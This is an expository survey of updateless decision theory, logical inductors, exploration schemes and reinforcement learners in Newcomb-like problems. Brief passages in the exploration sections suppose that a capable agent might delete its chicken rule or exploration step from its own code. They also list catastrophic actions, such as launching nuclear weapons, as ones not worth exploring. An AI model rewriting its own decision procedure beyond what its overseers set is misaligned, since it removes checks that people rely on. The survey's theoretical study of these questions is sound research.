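# Exploration and learning in updateless agents: designs and guarantees

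## Choosing a policy in advance, and why learning is then hard

In standard decision theory, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it has observed, then takes the action with the best expected result. An updateless agent instead compares complete plans using the beliefs it held before observing anything (its prior) and picks the plan with the best expected result. It then does whatever that plan prescribes for its situation, even when another action has come to look better. Dai (2009) posted the first version of this idea, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on the web forum LessWrong, where people came to call it updateless decision theory.

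A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might receive, so two possible observations and two possible actions make four policies. The agent compares whole policies instead of choosing the best output for the observation it has received, and this can change the result. Suppose someone copies an agent, tells one copy that its number is 1 and the other that its number is 2, and pays each of them $10 if they name different letters out of A and B. If each copy considers only what to output for its own number, both letters look equally good. The copies reason identically, so they break the tie the same way, name the same letter and get nothing. If each copy instead compares the four policies, it finds two that win, "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse. If both copies also break ties between policies in the same way, they choose the same winning policy and name different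 letters.

Most of the time it makes no difference whether an agent picks a policy in advance or picks an action after looking. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that when the two methods give different results, picking a policy does better. An agent choosing among policies can always choose the one that amounts to reacting to each observation as it comes, but an agent that reacts to each observation cannot always imitate the best policy. In their blackmail example, a researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy trading program has a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program wires the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying saves the program $50 million, so a program that decides after looking pays, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases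 the virus. If the program's policy is to refuse, the researcher foresees that too and does not release it.

That argument applies only to scores under the prior. It doesn't guarantee anything about the particular situation an agent ends up in, and it depends on the prior being good.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which an environment responds to a prediction of the agent is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

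The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way both boxes contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, endorses this argument. If the agent instead chooses a policy in advance, and the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 and taking both has an expected value of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is better whenever p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

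In this version the agent has no evidence about the contents before it chooses, so a policy is just a single action. The two answers differ over whether the agent may treat the prediction as varying with its choice. If the second box is transparent too, the agent sees the million before it decides, and taking both becomes more tempting. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* holds that taking both is then rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, though it grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most who take both leave with $1,000. The two sides disagree about whether "rational" describes the act, given the situation, or the rule that helped to produce the situation. Work on updateless learning mostly starts from the second view and asks how an agent could come to act on it.

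### Counterfactual mugging

Following the good policy in Newcomb's problem makes you richer, but in Nesov's (2009) *Counterfactual Mugging* it can lose you money. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn of the arrangement only after the coin has come up tails, and you will never deal with Omega again.

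Before the coin toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains you nothing. If you had known about the offer beforehand, you could have committed yourself to paying, for instance by promising a third party $1,000 if you ever refused Omega. LessWrong's reference entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the problem as inconsistency over time. An updateless agent pays when asked, while agents following causal decision theory or evidential decision theory (which scores an action by how good the news of taking it would be) refuse, even though they would have seen the value of agreeing before the toss.

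The expected value of paying depends on the prior. If the prior probability of heads is h, paying is worth $10,000h − $100(1 − h), which is positive whenever h is above roughly 1%, so paying is worthwhile even if the coin is heavily biased towards tails. The case for paying is less robust to doubts about who is asking. One reader of Nesov's post proposed a counterpart, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the prior puts probability q on meeting No-mega and 1 − q on meeting Omega, then with a fair coin refusing is worth $10,000q and paying is worth $4,950(1 − q), so refusing is better once q exceeds about 0.33. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega just because Omega has appeared, as others in the discussion suggested. It must have thought No-mega unlikely beforehand.

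An updateless agent still uses evidence. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is one half at the start and four ninths after one red ball. A Bayesian learner would state the same probabilities. The updateless agent's learning is contained in its policy, which specifies in advance how to respond to every history of draws. This is easy because the agent knows exactly how the urn works. For the general case, Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would form beliefs about the consequences of each output, and lists constructing one as an open problem.

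### The logical coin

The problem is harder when the outcome depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the toss with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, so Omega asks you for $100 and explains that it would have given you $10,000 had the digit been odd, provided you would have paid had it been even. Someone who has never calculated the digit should consider odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before, even though the digit could not have been odd.

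Readers objected that "what you would do if the digit were odd" may have no definite meaning. One asked whether the bargain should still stand if Omega used the number 0 in place of the digit, and how anyone would compute a case in which 0 is odd. Nesov replied that one could imagine editing the agent's program where the result of the digit calculation enters, and nowhere else. The parity of 0 enters in far more places, so that edit would be harder, though he thought it was still possible. The objector also suggested a simpler reading, which is to ask what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit is odd. Running the agent on that input gives a definite answer.

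A logical coin also changes the meaning of "in advance". With a metal coin, the agent chooses as it would have before it looked, but with a digit of pi it has to choose as it would have before it did the computation, and there seems to be no natural place to stop going back. In the post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), an agent that cannot compute the millionth digit writes a program to face Omega in its place, with all the computing power the program needs. The agent decides only whether the program should pay if asked, which is equivalent to taking or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 on an odd digit and loses $100 on an even one. An agent willing to bet on digits at all will take it. The post concludes that an agent that wants to act as it would have programmed its successor to act must keep an unchanging "logical prior", and go on paying even when the parity has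 become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post leaves open what such a prior would look like.

### Logical inductors

Ordinary probability theory can't model uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any true statement about a digit of pi follows from 1 + 1 = 2 (it follows from any statement), so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The standard model of a reasoner that is unsure about mathematics is the logical inductor, introduced in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016).

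The computation is divided into days. Each day, a slow theorem-prover publishes everything it has proved so far, and the inductor posts a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so we can read a price of 50 cents as a probability of 50%. Traders are computer programs that place orders to buy and sell shares based on the history of prices. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that it computes its orders for day n in time at most polynomial in n.

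Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share a day would risk a little money before the proof appeared, then make a sure profit of 50 cents on every later share, with no limit on the total. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market when its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not, where "possible" covers every assignment of true and false that fits what the prover has shown so far. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

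"Logical Induction" proves that computable logical inductors exist. Very roughly, the construction combines more and more traders into one and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades. Such prices need not exist if traders can switch abruptly between buying and selling. For example, suppose a sentence amounts to "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents", and a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above. That trader trades at every price. The definition therefore requires the size of each order to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

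Under this condition, prices converge, because a trader could otherwise buy at every dip and sell at every peak. Prices also come to reflect any pattern that an efficient program can spot, often long before the prover gets to the individual cases. Where there is no such pattern, prices come to match the frequencies. For example, if the digits of pi are hard to predict, "the nth digit is a 7" gets a price near 10% for large n. Similarly, the parity of a distant digit trades near one half early on, and near 0 or 1 once the inductor has had time to compute it, which is how we would want beliefs about a logical coin to behave. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and nearly all of the guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

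One can turn an inductor into an agent by using conditional prices. The price of X given Y is the price of "X and Y" divided by the price of Y, which is the price of a bet on X that is called off if Y turns out false. The agent uses these prices to compute its expected reward given each available action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

A logical inductor has no prior in the Bayesian sense. A Bayesian's beliefs at any moment are its prior conditioned on the evidence so far, so it can set the evidence aside and ask which policy the prior favours. An inductor's prices on day 1,000 are not its day-10 prices conditioned on something. The early prices also need not be reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one can set every price on day 23 to zero and the sequence still counts as a logical inductor, and they give an example in which a conditional probability on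 day 17 would be 1,200% if their definition did not cap it at one. The prices do approach a coherent probability distribution in the limit, but there every provable sentence has probability 1, so no uncertainty about the digit is left to be updateless about. Conditioning an inductor on an extra assumption can yield another inductor, but no corresponding operation removes the effect of a computation.

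Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes a problem in which an agent does worse because it does not choose its policy in advance. The agent sees a hidden bit and then takes either $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if a very powerful predictor, which cannot see the bit, expects that it would have taken the $5 on a 0. The best policy is to take $5 on a 0 and $10 on a 1. An agent that compares conditional expectations after seeing the bit takes $10 every time, because on a 1 it cannot control what it would have done on a 0, and on a 0 it cannot get the large reward. Before seeing the bit, the same agent might want to commit itself to taking $5 on a 0. Garrabrant thinks the case is less contrived than it looks, since people who keep secrets or play poker do something similar when they act the same way whatever secret or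 cards they hold.

### Learning about policies

In learning theory, regret is the gap between what an agent obtains and what the best policy would have obtained in the same environment. A class of environments is learnable if a single family of policies (for example, one for each length of time the agent cares about) has regret that shrinks towards zero in every environment in the class. Traps, which are actions whose bad consequences can never be undone, can make a class unlearnable. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one of which locks behind it for ever, and the class contains one environment for each position of the locking door. Whichever door the agent tries first, it loses everything in one of the two environments.

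For an updateless agent there is trouble even without traps, because the thing it needs to learn about is the policy. Imagine counterfactual mugging repeated for a thousand rounds. A policy of paying earns about $4.95 million. An agent that always refuses gets nothing on heads and nothing on tails, and no round ever shows it that the $10,000 exists. Suppose it experiments and pays now and then. Its records then show a loss of $100 each time it paid, since any reward arrives in other rounds, on heads, when nobody asked it for anything. The market inside a logical inductor doesn't help, because bets about an action the agent never takes are all called off, and a trader with absurd views about that action never loses money on them. (In Garrabrant's simplest example this can keep an agent taking $5 when $10 is on offer.)

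An agent that chooses its policy early, before the coin has landed, avoids refusing to pay, but it then relies on whatever it believed at the time. An inductor's prices may be nonsense in the first days, and a policy based on them could be wrong about the predictor, the payoffs and everything else that takes experience to learn. Waiting improves the prices but also reveals how the coin landed. With Nesov's payoffs, once the price of "the digit is odd" falls below about one cent, a policy of paying no longer looks worthwhile. So the agent has to commit after it has learned how predictors like Omega behave and before it has worked out the digit, and nothing guarantees that it will learn them in that order.

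## How an agent learns about actions it never takes

An agent can fail to learn about an untried action even when nobody is predicting the agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this with the 5-and-10 problem, in which a sequence of agents, one for each day, choose between $5 and $10 and get exactly what they take. Each agent takes whichever amount has the higher expected reward according to a logical inductor's conditional prices. Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor that makes the agents converge on the $5, so agents of this design are not guaranteed to end up taking the $10.

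### The rich trader

In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it places bets that push the expected reward to $5 given that the agent takes the 5, and to $0 given that it takes the 10, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about the 5, which were accurate. Its bets about the 10 were wildly wrong, but they are void because the agent didn't take the 10. The trader therefore has as much money the next day and makes the same bets again. Other traders may correctly value the 10 at $10, but they have too little money to move the price, and they can't earn more by betting on the 10 because their bets are void too.

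A conditional bet is a pair of ordinary trades. Suppose the price of X given Y is 30 cents. A trader buys one share in "X and Y" and sells 0.3 shares in Y. The sale exactly pays for the purchase, since the price of "X and Y" is 0.3 times the price of Y. If Y turns out true, the trader gains 70 cents if X is true and loses 30 cents if X is false. If Y turns out false, both kinds of share are worthless and nobody owes anything.

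The argument assumes that everyone knows each day's choice and reward by the next day. If that information takes longer to arrive, the trader can use the same strategy on days spaced further apart.

A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested giving some traders enough money, before each decision, to keep the price of every action at or above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that the rich trader still wouldn't lose any money. A bet conditional on an action is void if the agent doesn't take that action, however likely it seemed beforehand, so the agent has to actually take the 10 now and then for the trader to lose. The same reader asked whether a trader this rich and this perverse is representative of the difficulty. Eisenstat answered that inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to assume the worst. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent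 agents, though he called that a difficult question.

### Spurious counterfactuals

Agents that have no market and reason only by proof can make the same mistake. LessWrong's reference entry *5-and-10* (2026) gives an informal version, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible reasons that if it chooses the $5, then $5 must be more than $10, so it should choose the $5.

The formal version uses a model by Vladimir Slepnev, in which the agent knows its own source code and that of its world. The agent uses the standard axioms of arithmetic to search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, I get u". When it has proved one such statement for each action, it takes the action with the highest u. This can go wrong because, in logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent can prove that it won't take the 10, it can also prove "if I take the 10, I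 get 0". A statement like this, true only because its condition is false, is a spurious counterfactual.

It may seem that the agent would have to settle on the 5 for some other reason first. Löb's theorem removes that comfort. The theorem says that if arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", then arithmetic proves S. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the bad choice as follows:

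1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the 5.
2. Then there is a proof that it doesn't take the 10, and so a proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0".
3. If the agent finds that proof before the honest one, it records 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and takes the 5.
4. So if it is provable that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5. Arithmetic can prove this whole argument.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that the agent takes the 5. Arithmetic proves only true things, so the agent does take it.

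Step 3 can't hold for every agent, because the same argument would then also prove that the agent takes the 10. It holds only if arithmetic can prove that the agent's search would reach "if I take the 10, I get 0" before any other payoff for the 10. So this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous to the agent.

The source of the proofs can also cause the problem. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), builds an agent that obeys any valid proof that some action is best, and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The program that supplies the agent's proofs looks only for a proof that the agent gets 5 if it takes the 5 and at most 5 if it doesn't. If the program finds one, the agent takes the 5. The first half of the statement is then true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. The statement is therefore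 true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and ends up with $5 less than it could have had.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If the payoff from taking the 10 depends on a long calculation, the genuine proof is long, while the spurious proof can skip the calculation and stay short. A search that favours short proofs may therefore find the spurious one first.

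### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed the fix, known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before it looks at payoffs, the agent checks, for each action, whether there is a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes the action.

Suppose arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent would find the proof and take the 10, so arithmetic would have proved something false. Arithmetic doesn't prove false statements, so there is no such proof. There is no proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0" either, because together with the easy proof of "if I take the 10, I get 10" it would show that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent can therefore prove only the true payoffs, so it takes the 10 and never has to carry out its threat to take any action it proves it won't take.

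Benson-Tilsen studies agents with a halting oracle, a device that determines at once whether a statement is provable. For each action, these agents try the possible payoffs in some order and record the first one they can prove. Benson-Tilsen shows that the only orders that guarantee the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, start with the highest possible payoff for every action. In the 5-and-10 problem, leaving ties aside, the theorem implies that the agent takes the 5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the 5. An agent that tries 0 first for the 10 and 5 first for the 5 therefore takes the 5. Starting with the highest payoff is another form of the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it won't take the 10, it would immediately "prove" the top payoff for the 10 and take it.

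That helps make sense of cousin_it's comment under Garrabrant's post that an agent with a halting oracle, or one defined in modal logic (here, a logic of what is provable), doesn't need the chicken rule. cousin_it suggests that the first obstacle comes from the approximation rather than from what it approximates. An oracle isn't enough by itself, since some of Benson-Tilsen's agents have one and take the 5. But the usual modal agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the payoff it is checking, so it doesn't need a separate rule. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) describes this as an implicit exploration step.

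Benson-Tilsen has reservations about the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule from its code if it could. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to probabilities. An agent could take any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in one well-known framework this may only raise the action's probability to something infinitely small.

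Eisenstat observed that an agent using an inductor takes the 10 in the 5-and-10 problem if the inductor's prices respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to whatever the prover has already shown. "If I take the 10, I get $10" has a short proof, and once the prover finds it, no amount of money can hold the conditional price down. But this problem is only an illustration. The harder cases are those where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

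### Exploring at random

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches a market whose traders receive a possible action as an extra input. The agent runs the market once per action and compares the results. However, a trader's record counts only its trades on actions that earlier agents took, so a trader can keep predicting nonsense about the other actions. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to still suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

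The fix in Garrabrant's post is ε-exploration, where ε is a small number such as 1%. If the price of "I take the 5" is below ε, the agent takes the 5. If the price of "I take the 10" is below ε, it takes the 10. Otherwise it compares expected rewards as before. This resembles the chicken rule with a low price in place of a proof, except that here the rule sometimes does make the agent take the action.

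The agent is a deterministic program and has no coin to toss. Its randomness comes from the fact that an inductor puts prices on claims about its own prices. Garrabrant explained the trick in a talk, *What Would I Do* (2020). Take a program that goes left if the price of "I go left" is below 50 cents and goes right otherwise. If the price kept rising clearly above 50 cents, the program would go right every time it did so, and a trader who sold at those moments would always win. If it kept falling clearly below, a buyer would always win. The price must therefore approach 50 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which way the program will go. With a threshold of ε in place of one half, the program goes left about ε of the time. (The frequency doesn't have to settle down. The program might go left many times in a row, but the running share of lefts keeps coming back close to the threshold.)

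With exploration, the rich trader goes broke. On about 1% of days the agent takes the 10 regardless of the expected rewards, and each time the trader loses money on its bet that the 10 is worthless. Garrabrant's agents then converge on taking the 10 on all but about ε of days. Each agent learns mostly from the explorations of simpler agents earlier in the sequence. One reader of "Musings on Exploration" therefore thought the method could work even for a choice that an agent faces only once, because an agent with a very large brain could simulate one with a slightly smaller brain facing the same choice.

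Exploration is dangerous. If an agent explores each action 1% of the time, it will take a given bad action about ten times in a thousand decisions, and even once may be too many. "Musings on Exploration" lists launching a nuclear arsenal and overwriting one's own source code with random bits as actions not worth exploring. It also points out that an agent that explores forever in a world with traps is certain to fall into one. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a paper co-written by Marcus Hutter, similarly shows that in an environment that is at all difficult and dangerous, exploring enough to guarantee strong performance in the limit is enough to kill the agent.

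"Musings on Exploration" suggests that an agent should ideally explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by exploring. But the agents in Garrabrant's post score each day separately, so they can't count later benefits. The post also predicts that a capable agent would remove an exploration step from its own code. A reader disagreed, arguing that an agent might see that without the step it could no longer reason about the actions it doesn't take.

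Estimates for rare actions are also poor, because a conditional price is a ratio. If Y has a price of 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the price of "X and Y" becomes an error of 0.1 in the price of X given Y. Reducing ε saves money but makes this error larger, because it lowers the price of Y.

### Exploring less and less often

If actions have only short-term effects, an agent can explore with a probability that falls towards zero and lose almost nothing in the long run, but it isn't obvious how fast the probability can fall. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, starts with two schedules that fail. If the agent explores on day n with probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected total number of explorations is only 1, and a rich trader can survive that. If the probability is 1/n, the expected number is infinite, so a trader that makes misleading bets about the 10 every day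 goes broke. But the trader could make these bets only on days that are powers of two, when the agent explores with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The expected number of explorations on those days is finite, so if those are the important days, the agent does badly on all of them.

Traders can even prevent the explorations. In the discussion of the talk, Garrabrant described a second trader that holds the price of the neglected action just above the threshold, so the exploration clause never triggers. The trader loses a little each time because the agent won't take the action, which makes the price too high. But its total loss stays bounded if it does this only on extremely sparse days, when the threshold is tiny.

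The solution is to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that a trader could pick out. Only efficient programs can trade, so only efficiently computable sets of days matter. We can list these sets and give each set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the kth day in X, the set contributes p(X)/k to the agent's probability of exploring, and the total probability on a given day is the sum of the contributions from all the sets that contain it. Each infinite set's contributions add up to infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, but the total probability on day n still falls to zero as n grows.

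This guarantee concerns the very long run. If the powers of two have a weight of 1/1000, their own term brings the expected number of explorations to one only after about 10⁴³⁴ powers of two.

*A Difficulty with Density Zero Exploration* (2018) found a gap in the obvious proof that the explorations really happen. The proof supposes, for contradiction, that the agent explores only finitely often on some set of days. The price of "I explore today" is about 1/k on the kth of those days, so a trader could sell a share on each of them and collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. That works if the trader soon learns whether the agent explored. If it learns much later, it accumulates shares that might still have to pay out, and its possible losses have no bound, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market. If it waits to learn the result before each new sale, it sells on so few days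 that its total income may be finite.

The post still states a strong expectation that the agent explores infinitely often, and a later addition guarantees this under an extra assumption. If the agent always learns, within some delay it can easily compute, whether it explored, then one can choose days far enough apart that it learns whether it explored on each day before the next one. The agent explores infinitely often on those days, because the scheme covers every efficiently computable set.

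### Predictors of equal power

An agent that explores less often still learns the same thing each time it explores. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged, and it would give up a lot to have someone reset it. The best action therefore looks bad because of what would have caused the agent to take it. Exploration causes a milder version of this problem. The agent can take an action because it looks best or because the exploration clause triggered it, and the world may respond differently in the two cases.

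In Garrabrant's version of the 5-and-10 problem, the agent gets the amount it takes plus 100 times the market's price for "I take the 5". (Garrabrant divides the total by 1,000, which doesn't affect the choice.) This is close to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent.

Suppose the agent nearly always takes the 5. The price of "I take the 5" is then close to 1, so the agent earns about $105. Occasionally it explores and takes the 10. The market didn't predict this, so the price is still close to 1, and the agent earns about $110. It learns that the 10 pays $5 more and starts taking it. As it does, the price of "I take the 5" falls towards zero and the bonus falls with it, until the agent earns about $10. If it then explores the 5, the market doesn't predict that either, so the price stays near zero and the agent earns about $5. Both comparisons favour the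 10, so the agent keeps taking it and earns about $95 less than if it had always taken the 5.

The traders are right that taking the 10 adds $5, because on any given day the price is a fixed number that the agent can look up. Exploration works only because nobody in the market can foresee it, so the agent never learns from it what happens when the market expects the agent to take the 5. A much more powerful predictor would also foresee the explorations. Exploring the 5 would then earn $105 and exploring the 10 would earn $10, so the agent would learn to take the 5.

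Garrabrant describes the same thing happening in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. With the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Suppose the opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate the agent. When the agent explores defection, the opponent doesn't foresee it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2 and learns to defect. The opponent comes to predict this and defects too. Both end up with 1, and the agent never learns that its own behaviour caused the loss.

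### Exploring predictably

*Predictable Exploration* (2017) proposes exploring on a schedule that others can foresee. The agent then learns what happens when it takes an action reliably, rather than when the action comes as a surprise. In Garrabrant's example, the agent earns 105 on days when the market correctly predicts it will take the 5, and 10 on days when the market correctly predicts it will take the 10. After a few days of each, the 5 looks much better.

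However, if the agent's own inductor can foresee the schedule too, the problem of the rich trader returns. On an ordinary day, traders know that no exploration is coming, so bets about the other action are void again and its price can be anything. The post proposes that the agent decide using prices from a market that has run for less time, a solution it acknowledges is somewhat unprincipled. Traders in that early market can't foresee the explorations, so its conditional prices stay meaningful, though anyone who runs the market for longer can foresee them. The drawback is that the agent acts on less knowledge than it could have had.

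Predictable exploration still doesn't help with every game. If an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates on a known schedule, the other player has a reason to defect on those days, so the agent would probably learn to defect. Other games reward being hard to predict, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A reader of the post argued that the chicken rule and random exploration cut as many links as they can between an agent and whoever is predicting it, including the links that a partner in a prisoner's dilemma needs. An agent that explores predictable actions has the opposite problem, because it never learns what happens when it is unpredictable. The post therefore suggests exploring whole policies, such as "cooperate slightly more often than I expect the other player to", and using the early prices to choose among them.

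## Agents that learn from reward alone

The agents in the previous section reason about what an action would lead to, and they go wrong when nothing corrects their beliefs about actions they don't take. An agent that faces the same kind of choice many times can do without most of that reasoning. It can keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and accept whatever behaviour it settles on. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and reward, works this way.

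An agent that learns from reward alone needs no model of the predictor and never has to fix a policy before seeing the evidence. Reward is sometimes enough for it to learn a good policy. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor usually foresees each choice, including those the agent makes only to experiment, the agent gets far more reward from taking one box and learns to do so without any theory of why the reward is higher. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an early experiment on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, unmodified learners also settled on the actions with the highest expected utility.

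Learning from reward alone is harder when others know the agent's habits but can't foresee its individual choices. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and its records suggest that careful driving is well worth the extra time. But if many such cars then drive carefully every day, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Journeys then take much longer than the records suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

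### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues call their model of such cases a Newcomb-like decision process. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, and rules that give the next state and the reward for each action in each state. In a Newcomb-like process, those rules may also depend on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

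The paper's learners are value-based. They estimate the total reward to come for each action in each state, counting later rewards for less, and update the estimates after each step. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small share ε of the time. A softmax learner gives every action some probability and favours higher estimates more strongly as a parameter called the temperature falls.

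In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p. The predictor can read p but not the final choice, and it predicts one box with the same probability. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one box and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box holds 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Because taking both earns 5 more whatever p is, a learner that compares the two actions moves towards p = 0, where it earns 5. But the policy as a whole earns 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p on average, which is highest at p = 1, where the agent earns 10.

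A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The term comes from a philosophical doctrine that a decision is rational only if the chosen act still looks best once you have made the decision. In this game, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, and no policy earns less.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that no action is better than those the policy takes, given that policy. They assume that in the long run the learner almost always takes an action with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If the learner settled on a policy that kept taking one action when another was better given that policy, its estimates would approach the true values and the better action would end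 up with the higher estimate. The learner would then stop taking the worse action, which contradicts its having settled. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard rules for updating the estimates, satisfy the assumption about accuracy if the learner tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to the policy.

The theorem also creates a problem in counterfactual mugging. After tails, refusing leaves the agent $100 better off than paying, whatever its policy is, so a policy of paying isn't ratifiable.

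A learner may settle on a poor policy when a game has several ratifiable ones. Suppose the agent and an opponent who follows the same policy each choose A or B, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable. An agent that chooses B 99% of the time averages 0.99 when it chooses B and 0.02 when it experiments with A, so it has no reason to change. Choosing A a third of the time is also ratifiable, but earns only two thirds on average.

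An agent could avoid some of this by exploring less. If it may neglect some actions forever, the theorem requires only that the actions it keeps taking are equally good, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action. An agent that started by taking one box and never tried taking two could keep taking one, but an agent could equally keep taking two. Even this weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two actions always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but both rewards fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even mix. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505, but a learner would move away from this policy because the first action looks better.

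### Agents that never settle

Every environment that responds continuously to the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death will come for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting your policy. Bell and colleagues score survival as 10 and dying as 0. If you stay with probability p, Death is in Damascus with probability p, so on average staying earns 10(1 − p) and fleeing earns 10p. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and earns 5.

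An ε-greedy learner can't follow that policy, because at any moment it strongly favours one city. With ε at 1%, while the learner mostly stays in Damascus, Death is nearly always there, so staying earns about 0.1 on average and the rare trips to Aleppo earn about 9.9. Aleppo soon has the higher estimate, and the learner switches. Death then switches too, and the estimates reverse again. Over many days the learner may spend half its time in each city, as the best policy would, but it survives on only about 2% of days because Death responds to its current policy.

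Softmax learners can do better because they can hold an even mix by keeping the two estimates close together. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flee with probability 2/3. They lowered the temperature as 1/n^α, where n is the step number, and ran 20,000 learners for 5,000 steps at each of many values of α. The learners reliably found the policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the success rate had a marked kink at α = 0.5. To check that the kink was real, they ran 510,000 learners at each value they tried between 0.5 and 0.55.

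Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues construct a game with three actions in which only an even mix is ratifiable, and prove that the softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges. Near the even mix, an action's reward rises the more often the agent takes it, so any small imbalance grows. The agent earns about 2 at the even mix, but at most 1/3 on average once the probability of any action falls below 1/4.

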